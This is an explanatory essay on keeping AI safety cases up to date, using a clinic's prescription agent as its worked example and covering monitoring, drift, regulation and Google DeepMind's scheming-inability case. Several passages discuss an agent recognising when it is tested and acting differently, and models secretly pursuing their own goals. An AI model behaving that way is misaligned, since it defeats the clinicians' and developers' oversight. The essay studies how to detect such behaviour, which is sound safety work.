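The clinic can remove many of the clues that a test is under way. It can use real messages from past patients, much as OpenAI replayed real conversations to predict a new model's behaviour. It can also give the agent the same instructions in tests as in service. If it switches off the prescription tool for a test, the tool should still appear to work, since an error message could reveal the test.

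Clinicians should also check some live requests, without the agent being able to tell which ones. Checking 50 a day, picked at random, would take two and a half hours a day and cover 2,100 requests between updates. Finding no errors in that sample would show only that the error rate is likely below 1 in 700, so it could not rule out rare errors. But the sample can show whether common errors are as frequent in service as in the tests. If the agent referred 1 percent of test messages unnecessarily, clinicians would expect about 21 such referrals in the sample. If they found 60, the clinic would know that its test messages were unlike the ones patients send, or that the agent treated them differently.

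## Keeping the safety argument up to date

The clinic now has run-time checks, a comparison of the old and new versions, and a record of past requests. None of these alone is enough to show that the agent is acceptably safe. A safety case combines them in a structured argument that other people can examine. It can also help the clinic work out what it no longer knows after the supplier replaces the model.

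The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan recount in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). Carmakers, healthcare organisations and others have since adopted them. Engineers are supposed to start the case when they start the design and keep it current until they retire the system.

### A safety case for the prescription agent

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. Evidence, such as a test result, establishes a fact. An argument is the reason the evidence, or a set of smaller claims, is enough to support a larger claim. Engineers also write down the assumptions they rely on but do not prove within the case.

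Writers sometimes leave out the argument that connects the evidence to the claim. Feakins and colleagues point to a published framework that goes straight from evidence to the claim that an AI system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack. The clinic would make the same mistake if it wrote that its agent was safe because it had passed on all 3,000 test messages. A reader could not tell why 3,000 messages were enough, or what the test had to do with doses.

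A fragment of the clinic's safety case might look like this:

| Part of the case | Content | After a new model version |
|---|---|---|
| Main claim | At most 1 in 100,000 requests leads to harm | Fails until the clinic restores the parts below |
| Argument | A patient can come to harm if a prescription breaks a rule, if the agent misses a message that needs a clinician, or if a clinician answers too late | In doubt, because the new version may cause harm in another way |
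| Claim 1 | No prescription that breaks the rules on dose or interval reaches a pharmacy | Stands |
| Evidence for claim 1 | Tests of the monitor, which checks every prescription | Stands, if the monitor is the same |
| Claim 2 | The agent misses at most 1 in 1,000 messages that need a clinician | Fails |
| Evidence for claim 2 | The agent passed on all 3,000 test messages | Fails, because the old version took the test |
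| Assumption A | 5 percent of requests need a clinician | Stands, because it depends on the patients |
| Assumption B | At most one missed message in ten leads to harm | In doubt, because the new version may miss more dangerous messages |
| Claim 3 | A clinician answers every referral within four hours | In doubt |
| Evidence for claim 3 | Staff have answered up to 200 referrals a day on time | Stands, but the new version may refer more than 200 |

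Under claim 2 and the two assumptions, missed messages lead to harm in at most

0.05 × 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.000005

of requests, or 1 in 200,000. That uses half of the limit in the main claim and leaves the other half for other errors.

"Fails" in the table means that the clinic has lost its reason to believe a statement, which may still be true. To restore claim 2, the clinic can run the 3,000 messages again, but it has to check assumption B separately. Suppose the new version misses as few messages as the old one, but half of the missed messages now lead to harm because they mention chest pain instead of mild swelling. The rate of harm from missed messages could then reach 1 in 40,000, and the main claim could be false even though the agent passed the same test.

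A medicine shortage would affect a different part of the case. The test results would still be valid for the kinds of message they covered, but the share of requests that need a clinician could rise from 5 to 10 percent. Missed messages could then use up the whole limit. To find such effects quickly, the clinic needs to know what each statement in the case depends on. *Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry* proposes a map of an agent's dependencies, including its models, data sources, permissions and the people or systems that use its output. Software would rerun a set of checks whenever a dependency changed. The checks are meant to catch operational failures early, but they cannot prove that an open-ended agent is always right.

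### Testing the argument while the system is in use

According to DNV, organisations that maintain their assurance cases by hand often update them only sporadically, so the case gradually stops describing the system. DNV promotes its own method as the remedy, but researchers had identified the problem years earlier. *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* (Denney, Pai and Habli, 2015) proposed a safety case that engineers revise as they learn from a system in operation. The engineers would identify the most important doubts in the argument, monitor data that bear on them, analyse how the data affect their confidence, and respond by changing the system or the case.

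UL 4600, a US safety standard for self-driving vehicles (current edition: UL, *Evaluation of Autonomous Products*, 2023), makes part of this idea a requirement by having companies that follow it use safety performance indicators. Koopman and Kane (2021), in *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)*, define one as a measurement with a threshold that tests a particular claim in the safety case. If the measurement is on the wrong side of the threshold, the claim is false and the company has to correct its argument. Passengers care how smoothly a car takes a corner, but that is a safety performance indicator only if a claim in the safety case depends on it.

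A single accident does not always falsify a claim. In Koopman and Kane's example, a safety case allows one incident of a certain type per 100 million kilometres. When an incident happens, the company has to check the whole fleet's record to judge whether it was the one the safety case allowed for or part of a trend.

The clinic's claim 2 similarly allows one missed message every ten days, or about three in 30 days. If the clinic set the threshold at eight in 30 days, an agent that only just met the claim would reach the threshold by chance about 1 percent of the time. However, *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) warns that a claim can be false even when its indicator looks normal. If patients and doctors reported only one missed message in ten, an agent that missed 40 in a month would generate about four reports, half the threshold.

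When an indicator shows that a claim is false, engineers still need to know how much more dangerous the system has become. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) addresses this with the example of an aircraft that steers itself along a runway. A neural network estimates the aircraft's position from camera images, and several safeguards keep the aircraft from running off the side. One safeguard takes control away from the network when it performs badly. In clear weather, the operator might delay that intervention so that aircraft spend less time on the runway. If nothing goes wrong, the operator might then relax another safeguard. The safety margin shrinks even though there have been no accidents, a process called practical drift.

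Denney and Pai start from an overall target, such as one sideways runway overrun per million taxi operations, and work out how reliable each safeguard must be to meet it. If a safeguard performs worse in service, engineers can recalculate the risk. The same calculation could show that they can safely relax a rule. The paper uses illustrative figures, so it demonstrates the method but gives no evidence that airlines would catch practical drift in time.

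At the clinic, doctors might start answering referrals within six hours instead of four. If no patient came to harm, they might see no reason to tell whoever maintains the safety case. An indicator that tracks response times would reveal the change, and the clinic could then restore the four-hour limit or find out whether six hours is safe.

### Reviewing the whole case at intervals

Indicators can test only the claims someone has thought to measure. Nuclear operators therefore also re-examine the whole safety case at fixed intervals. European Union law requires them to reassess each plant at least every ten years, and the International Atomic Energy Agency recommends a similar interval.

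In a periodic safety review, the operator checks whether the original safety case still holds for the plant as it is now, and compares the plant with current standards as well as those in force when it was built. The agency's guide covers 14 subjects, including ageing equipment, external hazards, experience at other plants and the way the organisation manages safety. The operator then works out which improvements are reasonable. A plant may match its original design and still need better flood protection because scientists have raised their estimates of how high the water could rise.

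The clinic's supplier would release about 87 model versions in ten years, so the clinic would need a much shorter review interval. Once a year, after eight or nine updates, it could check whether the safety case still makes sense as a whole, instead of looking at individual changes. For example, the case might assume that few missed messages lead to harm because pharmacists question patients who come to collect their medicine. If most patients switched to home delivery during the year, that assumption would no longer be justified, even though the switch involved no change to the agent and crossed no threshold.

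### Safety cases for frontier AI

Interest in safety cases for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, grew quickly in 2024. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) argued that developers could already write rudimentary ones, but left open when and how to update them after a model's release. That year, Cârlan and colleagues proposed dynamic safety cases for such models and demonstrated the approach on a template for cyber risks. According to Lee and colleagues, a dynamic safety case would link claims to live measurements, and software would help revise the case when the system changed.

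Lee and colleagues later reviewed 112 studies and developed reusable argument patterns, including one for systems that keep changing. They point out that when a supplier updates a model without announcing it, an application's safety case can end up describing a model that is no longer in use, a problem that no argument format can solve.

*Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of AI models that predict how their surroundings will change, uses the term "assurance renewal" for deciding whether an earlier safety claim still applies to a changed system. It recommends testing each update on fixed sets of normal and difficult cases, then trying it in service before giving it full authority. It also warns that a successful adaptation is no evidence that the system is still safe.

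Feakins and colleagues argue that most work on frontier AI starts the safety case too late. Developers finish a model, test it for dangerous abilities and argue that it is safe to release because they found none. Aircraft engineers also test engines, such as by firing birds into them, but their safety case rests on decisions made throughout the design as well. An AI developer could record why it chose a training method or removed certain material from the training data. The clinic has no access to most of those decisions, so its own case must rely more on tests and on limits around the model.

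Buysse, Tloul and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Dynamic Safety Cases for Cobots*, found few practical applications of dynamic safety cases, even outside AI, ten years after the idea was first proposed.

### What AI developers have committed to

Two current schemes require AI developers to revisit their safety arguments at intervals. Under the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary policy on catastrophic risks, Anthropic publishes recurring risk reports. The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) covers general-purpose models that pose systemic risks (those large enough to affect society as a whole). Developers that sign it write a report on each such model for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them. Developers may also comply with the AI Act in other ways, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains.

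| | Anthropic's risk reports | Model reports under the EU code |
|---|---|---|
| Regular interval | Every three to six months | At least every six months for a developer's most capable models, with exceptions, for example if the model has not changed |
| What triggers an earlier update | The public release of a model significantly more capable than those already analysed, or a finding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks | Reasonable grounds to believe that the justification for accepting the risks no longer holds, for example after further training, new tools or a serious incident |
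| Deadline after a trigger | On release for a public model, within 30 days of the finding for an internal one | Before release if the developer is making the change deliberately, otherwise within a reasonable time |
| Main readers | The public, with some passages removed | The AI Office |

The EU code's trigger is closer to the logic of a safety case because it depends on whether the justification still holds, while Anthropic's depends mainly on how capable or risky a new model is compared with earlier ones. Both leave the developer to judge whether a change is large enough to count. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin adds that developers must repeat the full systemic risk assessment before updating a model report, which gives them a reason to decide that a small change does not count.

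A short interval between evaluations can also lower their quality. In 2024, Anthropic completed a set of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. Anthropic (2026) reports that the delay allowed better tests, and that the company extended the interval to six months to avoid rushing them. It introduced its current risk reports in February 2026.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, resembles a safety case. It breaks its argument about misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers did not intend, into numbered claims. One claim is that the models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly. The report also lists reasons the argument could be wrong, including that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

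METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined another part of the report, on AI that speeds up AI research. METR, an organisation that assesses risks from AI, agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. It published the review on 5 November, 113 days after 15 July. A supplier that updated its model every six weeks would have released at least two new versions in that time.

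The rules for the reports change too. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, and the August report describes a revised threshold for automating AI research. Anyone comparing two reports therefore has to check whether the models, the threshold or both have changed.

These reports can add only a little to the clinic's safety case. Anthropic's policy concerns catastrophes, and the EU code applies to models, not to the systems other companies build with them. A supplier could meet every deadline without finding out whether its model recognises a side effect of amlodipine.

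### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, an RAF Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a recent safety case. It took nearly four years and more than £400,000 to produce, according to the official inquiry, quoted in *Normalisation of Deviance* in the London Review of Books.

Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the inquiry, published the Nimrod Review in 2009. He called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and concluded that careful work would have revealed the fire risk and prevented the accident. The people involved had widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* reports his finding that this assumption had made writing the case essentially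 a "tick-box" exercise. In a 2013 speech published by the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, he recalled that the Ministry of Defence had outsourced the work and received "a large amount of paper which said that the aircraft was safe".

Engineers call this "paper safety". An AI developer or a clinic could make the same mistake just as easily. After eight updates without a reported injury, the clinic's staff might assume that the ninth was safe too. They could then change the version number in the safety case, attach the latest test results and sign it. They would be using past experience as a reason to stop looking for problems. Past experience is still legitimate evidence, and Anthropic uses its experience with earlier models as one of several arguments in its risk report.

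Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in 2011 that the safety case format encourages confirmation bias, because people who have to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and to discount evidence that it isn't. She recommends that analysts set out to show that the system is unsafe. If she is right, updating a safety case more often could worsen the bias, because each update would give its writers another chance to confirm what they already believed.

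In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject some objections to safety cases, such as the idea that engineers write them only at the end of development, but accept that confirmation bias is a credible concern.

### Looking for reasons to doubt the case

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's Assurance 2.0 method tries to make doubt part of the safety case. Its users look for defeaters, which are specific reasons why a claim may be false or an argument may not work. They have to answer each defeater or explain why the remaining risk is acceptable. They can also write a counter-case, a structured argument that the system is not safe enough. The aim is to leave no credible doubt that could change the conclusion.

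One defeater for the clinic's claim 2 is that clinicians wrote the 3,000 test messages more clearly than patients would. The clinic could answer it by adding messages from real patients. Another defeater is that the agent may recognise when it is being tested. The clinic can investigate this but may never fully rule it out. If doubt remains, the clinic would have to record it and reduce its possible consequences, for instance by having clinicians check more live requests.

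*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to a safety case published by Google DeepMind. The company had argued that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. It reasoned that a model would need to be aware of its situation and be as good at stealth as the best humans to cause such harm, and tests suggested that Gemini lacked these abilities.

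The reviewers looked for examples of severe harm without stealth. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, costing the firm over $460 million. Nobody had hidden either change, yet ordinary controls failed to stop them from reaching important systems. These examples weaken the claim that a model would need exceptional stealth to cause such harm, though they do not show that Gemini could cause it.

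The reviewers also could not tell whether the case covered only the model or also its memory and tools, or how long it was supposed to remain valid. The missing time limit matters because the case relies on the model lacking certain abilities, and developers keep trying to improve some of them. For example, a model that understands its situation better is also a more useful assistant. The reviewers recommend that such a case state in advance what behaviour would invalidate it. The clinic could apply this by stating that claim 2 lapses whenever the model version changes or clinicians find eight missed messages in 30 days.

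The review shows that outsiders can find serious gaps with this method, but it is not an independent test because Bloomfield took part. Google DeepMind may also have intended the case as research, while the reviewers judged it by the standards for a release. The review took about four person-months over three months, during which the clinic's supplier would have released two new models.

### Do safety cases work?

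Habli and colleagues, who work on safety cases, describe the evidence for the value of safety cases as "poor". The main study they found drew on interviews with practitioners and published literature, little of which was systematic. Reports of successful projects are hard to compare because the systems differ. No company is likely to build the same aircraft with and without a safety case to compare their safety.

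Safety cases may still work despite the lack of evidence, and other safety methods have rarely had rigorous tests either. Habli and colleagues therefore ask whether safety cases do more good than other uses of the same time and money, such as following detailed rules written for one kind of product. The clinic's 15,000 hours of checking would compete for the same budget.

They also raise the possibility that writing a safety case helps mainly because it forces engineers to understand their system. If so, a dynamic safety case whose argument is updated automatically by software could lose much of that benefit. The clinic could let software mark the statements that a new model version puts in doubt, but require a clinician to write down why each one holds for the new version. Before the clinic switched, a colleague who had not worked on the update could spend a day writing the best argument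 against it.

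## Watching a system in service

The clinic's safety case depends on statements about its patients and staff as well as its agent, and any of these can stop being true between updates. Post-market monitoring is the systematic collection of evidence about a product after people start using it. Complaints are part of that evidence, but a patient whose symptom the agent ignored may never learn of the mistake, so the clinic also has to look for errors itself.

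### The monitoring loop

Monitoring works as a loop. A clinic chooses an indicator, sets a threshold, collects results and investigates when they cross the threshold. It then acts on what it finds and keeps measuring to see whether the action worked.

Suppose clinicians check 50 random live requests each day and normally find that the agent referred 1 percent unnecessarily. The clinic wants to know if that rate rises to 3 percent. A single day's count would not help much, because clinicians would find no unnecessary referrals on about 60 percent of days when the rate is 1 percent, and on about one day in five even when it is 3 percent.

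Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026), in *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, recommend a method that hospitals have used to monitor surgery. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart adds up small pieces of evidence that performance has changed. After each checked request, the clinic updates a running score:

*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *w*ₜ).

The weight *w* compares how likely the result is at the two rates. An unnecessary referral adds ln(0.03/0.01), or about 1.10, and any other result adds ln(0.97/0.99), or about −0.02. The score can't fall below zero, so a good month does not offset a bad week that follows it. With a threshold of 4, the chart would detect a rise to 3 percent after about five days on average. If nothing had changed, it would give a false alarm about once every five months. A lower threshold would give earlier warnings but more false alarms.

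| Indicator | Threshold | Source of the data | What the clinic checks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for a substitute medicine | More than 60 in a day, when 40 is usual | The agent's log | Whether a medicine has run short |
| Unnecessary referrals | A CUSUM score of 4 | 50 live requests a day | Whether the messages or the agent changed |
| Missed messages that need a clinician | Eight in 30 days | Live checks and reports from patients and pharmacists | Whether the misses share a cause |
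| Time to answer a referral | Any longer than four hours | The clinicians' queue | The number of referrals and of staff on duty |

An alarm alone does not show what caused it. If unnecessary referrals rise, the agent may have become more cautious, patients may be writing less clearly, or a new clinician may be judging referrals more strictly. The clinic could give some of last month's requests to the current agent and ask the new clinician to grade the results. If the agent makes the same decisions as before but the clinician grades more of them as unnecessary, the agent did not cause the rise.

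### Three kinds of drift

Drift is a gradual change in a system's inputs, surroundings or performance while it is in service. An agent's inputs can drift even if the right answer to each message stays the same. Suppose the clinic takes over a neighbouring practice whose patients are older and take eight medicines each. The agent then receives many more long messages that mix several requests, and such messages were rare in its tests. The clinic can detect this change from the agent's log without knowing whether any decision was right.

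The correct answer can also change while the inputs stay the same. Suppose a regulator warns that a lasting cough in patients on a certain medicine may be a sign of lung damage. Before the warning, the agent could safely renew the prescription of a patient who wrote, "Still have my usual cough, please send my tablets." Now it should refer the same message to a clinician. The log would look normal, and the clinic's stored test messages would still list renewal as the right answer, so they would mark a correct referral as an error. Someone has to monitor safety warnings and relabel the tests.

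In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital switched off a model that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Finlayson and colleagues reported in 2021 that the hospital did so because COVID-19 had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis and the model was raising false alarms.

The way people use a system can drift too. The clinic's patients may learn that mentioning a symptom delays their tablets, so they stop mentioning symptoms. The agent then renews more prescriptions and refers fewer, as it would if patients had become healthier. A clinician who checks these renewals will find nothing wrong, because the patients left their symptoms out of the messages. To discover the problem, the clinic would have to look beyond the messages, for example by having a pharmacist phone 20 patients a week and ask how they feel.

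### The Epic sepsis model

The Michigan hospital's sepsis model came from Epic Systems, whose software stores patient records at many US hospitals. In 2021, Michigan researchers published a test of the model on nearly 40,000 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019. They measured its AUC, which is how often it gave a higher risk score to a patient who developed sepsis than to one who did not. Guessing would score 50 percent. The model scored 63 percent, while Epic's fact sheet gave 76 to 83 percent, according to *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds* in Becker's Hospital Review. At the alert threshold the researchers studied, the model missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis.

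Part of the gap came from disagreement about what counted as a correct prediction. The researchers did not count warnings that came after a clinician had already intervened. Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that one of them said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a different definition of when sepsis begins, based on billing codes. He considered that definition imprecise and of little clinical meaning.

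The study shows that a supplier's figures may not hold at a particular hospital, not that the model had become worse over time. Later research, reported by Malcom in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, found that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions, which are arguably the hospitals that most need good warnings.

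Epic has since released a second version. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems and found an AUC between 82 and 92 percent. The new version performed much better, but its performance still varied widely between institutions, and most alerts were false. The researchers advise each hospital to test the model on its own patients.

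The second version also shows how much depends on the choice of indicator. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* analysed the same predictions in two ways:

| | Each hospital stay counts once | Each prediction counts separately |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 86% | 62% |
| Share of alerts that were right | 14.5% | About 4% |

Nurses receive alerts one at a time, so the second column is closer to their experience. They would see about 24 false alerts for every true one, and might reasonably start to ignore the alerts. The clinic has a similar choice between counting errors per request and per patient. If an agent wrongly renews 1 request in 1,000, a patient who asks 13 times a year has about a 1 in 77 chance of a wrong renewal that year.

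Independent checks of this kind are still uncommon. According to TechTarget, researchers at Northwell Health, a US hospital group, reviewed outside tests of Epic's prediction tools published between January 2018 and August 2025. The review included 22 studies from 34 sites, while the sepsis model alone has been used at hundreds of hospitals.

### Recalls and injury reports

Recalls show more broadly what goes wrong after approval. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, a 2025 research letter in JAMA Health Forum, examined 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. It found 182 recalls affecting 60 of the devices, or about 6 percent. About 43 percent of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and the most common causes were diagnostic or measurement errors.

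The early recalls suggest that testing before approval missed faults that soon appeared in use. But the clinic can't use the 6 percent figure to work out how often AI goes wrong. A recall may concern a part of the device that has nothing to do with AI, people have more chances to notice a fault in a widely used product, and a device that fails without anyone noticing never reaches the list.

Reports of injuries and malfunctions have the same weakness. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, by Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), examined 943 reports about AI devices in the FDA's database from 2010 to 2023. A handful of products accounted for nearly all of them. The researchers concluded that the database is a poor fit for AI because its forms are designed to record a particular event, whereas drift may slightly worsen thousands of decisions. If a model becomes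 less accurate for elderly patients, each error may look like bad luck to the doctor who sees it. A device with no reports may be safe, or its users may have been unable to recognise its errors.

### What US and European rules require

The FDA's main advice on monitoring AI devices is still a draft. FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) recommends that manufacturers look for declining performance themselves, in addition to reporting the injuries and malfunctions they learn about. A monitoring plan would cover:

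- how the manufacturer will measure changes in performance and judge their effect on safety
- how it will watch for likely causes, such as new kinds of patients, corrupted data or changes in users' behaviour
- how it will release corrections in time
- how it will tell users what it found

The FDA warns that people may be slow to notice a decline in a device's performance when a process is highly automated, or when one professional uses the device and another sees the patient later. Both conditions apply to the clinic, whose agent renews prescriptions that a pharmacist hands over.

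Even the draft would not require such a plan for every device. The FDA generally doesn't ask for one in a 510(k) submission, the route for devices similar to one already on sale. It may require a plan for a new type of device, or make it a condition of approval for the highest-risk devices. The final version of the guidance was on the agency's lower-priority list for fiscal 2026. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that it is now among the top priorities for fiscal 2027, which ends in September 2027.

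In 2025, the FDA also asked how to measure AI devices' performance in real use and deal with data drift, according to Katten's *FDA Seeks Stakeholder Feedback on AI-Enabled Medical Device Performance* (2025). Industry groups oppose a universal monitoring requirement. AdvaMed, which represents device makers, argues that existing quality rules already provide "robust mechanisms" and that duplicate requirements could harm safety and innovation, according to MedTech Dive. AdvaMed has a point about uniform rules, because software that measures a bone on an X-ray needs less monitoring than an agent that prescribes drugs. But hundreds of hospitals adopted the first Epic model before an outside test showed how poorly it could perform.

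Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them in service. A provider must include a monitoring plan in the system's technical documentation. It must also actively collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's life, and use them to judge whether the system still complies with the Act. Where relevant, it must examine how the system interacts with other AI systems. This could reveal problems like the one at Schnurr's hospital, where another supplier's alarm system became less reliable after one supplier recalibrated a risk score. Makers of medical devices can build these tasks into the monitoring that device law already requires.

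The article does not set thresholds or specify how many cases a provider must check. It also has little practical effect until the postponed rules for high-risk systems apply.

### Less certainty before approval, more monitoring after it

On 18 August 2026, the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that is not guidance and changes no policy. It leaves open whether the agency has the legal power to do what it describes. Eglovitch (2026) explains in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* that the agency is considering a new approach because the range of possible inputs and outputs is so wide that testing a representative sample may not be feasible.

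The paper places each function of a device on a grid. One axis measures how independently the function acts, and the other measures how bad the consequences could be if someone relied on a wrong output. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, lists four levels of independence, which the clinic could apply to possible tasks for its agent:

| Level of independence | Milder consequences | More severe consequences |
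|---|---|---|
| Informs without directing | Explains what a hay-fever tablet does | Lists the side effects of a blood thinner |
| Directs someone to act | Suggests when to apply a skin cream | Tells a patient with chest pain whether to seek emergency care |
| Acts under a clinician's supervision | Drafts a renewal of the cream | Drafts a renewal of the blood thinner |
| Acts alone | Renews the cream | Renews the blood thinner |

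Risk rises towards the bottom right. The FDA's examples show that risk doesn't depend only on how independently the software acts. Advice on whether to go to hospital with chest pain ranks high even though the software only gives information, according to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). Software that prescribes antibiotics on its own for a confirmed throat infection ranks below software that starts clot-dissolving treatment on its own for a stroke. The clinic could use the grid to divide its agent's work, letting it renew skin cream prescriptions on its own but requiring a clinician to approve every blood thinner prescription.

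Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the FDA's paper doesn't say how much testing or monitoring the agency would expect in each region of the grid, or how the grid relates to the existing classes of medical device. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the grid's two axes but asks the agency to refine them.

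For devices already in use, the paper describes three forms of monitoring. A manufacturer could periodically rerun the tests the device passed before approval, a practice the FDA calls re-benchmarking. Independent clinicians could review samples of real inputs and outputs, and the manufacturer could monitor for drift. Re-benchmarking would test the complete device, not just its underlying model, so it could reveal the effect of a supplier's update. But it would not detect that patients had stopped mentioning symptoms, because the test messages would still contain them.

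The paper suggests additional tests for agents, such as whether an agent plans within its safety limits, notices when a tool has failed and stops for human approval before an irreversible step. The FDA also asks whether agents' use of tools and reduced opportunities for human review call for further oversight, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Another question is whether "machine-based supervisory agents" could do some of the monitoring.

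The most important question is whether the FDA should "accept greater premarket uncertainty" about a device's benefits and risks if the manufacturer monitors it more closely afterwards. Innolitics, a consultancy that has lobbied for this approach and sells testing services, argues that a study before approval tests one version on one group of patients, months before launch. Monitoring can find failures that nobody predicted, and a small company may not be able to afford a large study before it has any income. The argument is especially strong for the clinic, whose agent switches to a new model every six weeks.

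However, monitoring finds some errors only after they have affected patients. Suppose a new version wrongly renews 1 request in 1,000, or two a day. Clinicians who check 50 of the 2,000 daily requests would find one of these errors every 20 days on average, by which time the agent would have made about 40. Checking 200 requests a day would cut this to about ten errors but take ten hours of clinicians' time each day. Relying on such checks is reasonable when errors are frequent, visible and easy to reverse, but not when they are rare and can kill. Preventing those errors requires limits that the agent cannot cross.

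Lenz doubts that the agency will go far in this direction. Earlier FDA guidance already allowed some questions about effectiveness to be answered with data collected after approval, but in her experience the agency has been reluctant to accept such data in place of evidence gathered before approval. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that monitoring standards are "still looser than they should be" and that it often remains unclear who must ensure that performance doesn't decline. If she is right, a regulator that relaxed its checks before approval would depend on a safeguard that is not yet in place.

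There is little experience with generative AI in medical devices. A US government spokesperson told MedTech Dive in September 2026 that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, but none that used generative AI. Innolitics, however, points to UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in December 2025. UpDoc follows up patients between visits, combining a conversation run by a language model with a fixed protocol. Comments on the discussion paper closed in October, and RAPS's *GenAI* reports more than 500 submissions with conflicting advice. According to Covington, formal policy could take months or years.

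### Readiness checks for workplace agents

Many agents will never come before a medical regulator, including those that staff without engineering training build for legal, purchasing or personnel work. These staff may treat an agent like a spreadsheet. *Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry* describes an agent in the legal department of a large aerospace company that had begun to handle sensitive work. When someone asked how the company would find out if the agent stopped working correctly, and whom it would alert, nobody knew.

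The paper's approach starts with its map of the agent's dependencies. The organisation uses this map to write a "readiness contract", which sets the minimum conditions for treating the agent as fit for use. Software checks these conditions on a schedule and whenever a dependency changes.

Suppose the clinic's password for the drug-interaction database expires, and the database returns an empty list instead of an error. The agent reads the empty list as "no interactions" and keeps renewing prescriptions. The database still meets the operating-domain statement, which requires it to respond. A readiness check could query the database every hour about two medicines that are known to interact dangerously. If no warning came back, the software would stop the agent. At a steady 83 requests an hour, the fault could affect at most about 83 requests before the next check.

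When a check fails, the software classifies the problem and suggests a remedy. It must also distinguish what it has confirmed from what it could not check. If the clinic cannot see when a supplier last updated its data, the software should report "unknown", because the lack of an error message does not prove that the data are current. Each agent also needs a named owner to receive these findings. If the pharmacist who set up the clinic's agent leaves and the warnings still go to her old address, the checks are useless. The framework therefore treats a missing owner as a fault in itself, and an agent without one as not ready for use.

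In the paper, how closely an agent is monitored depends on how much harm a failure could do. An agent that drafts meeting notes may need only an occasional check and a message to its owner if it fails. One that issues prescriptions should be checked often and, if it fails, restricted until someone has fixed the cause. More frequent checks find faults sooner but take more effort and produce more false alarms.

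The researchers built a trial version and gave it six invented scenarios, such as a missing source document, a tool error and an agent without an owner. It reached the expected conclusion in all six. This tests whether the idea can work at all, but does not estimate how many real faults the software would miss. The trial version is a custom chatbot running on a language model, so it could fail for the same reasons as the agents it checks.

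### When another model does the grading

Readiness checks can confirm that a database works, but not that the agent gave a patient good advice. Someone has to read the advice, and clinicians can't read all of it. Many organisations therefore use an AI judge, a model that grades another model's output against written criteria.

Abou Mrad and colleagues collected evidence that such judges miss dangerous errors. In one study, eight judge designs were good at recognising added or altered facts in a clinical note, but little better than chance at noticing missing facts. In another, judges asked to pass or fail medical answers passed 89 to 100 percent of those that physicians had rated unsafe. A judge might therefore approve a reply from the clinic's agent that leaves out when to seek emergency help.

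A judge can agree with clinicians most of the time and still miss every dangerous case. If 5 percent of the clinic's requests need a clinician, a judge that approved every renewal would agree with the clinicians 95 percent of the time. The clinic should instead measure the share of known errors that the judge catches, and have clinicians check a random sample of the outputs it approved, without seeing its verdict.

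The judge can also drift if its supplier updates it or the clinic rewords its criteria. In an audit of three commercial systems that write notes for doctors, changing only the judge's instructions raised the share of suspected errors it confirmed from 9.3 to 79.0 percent. If the clinic had made such a change mid-year, its agent would suddenly have seemed many times worse.

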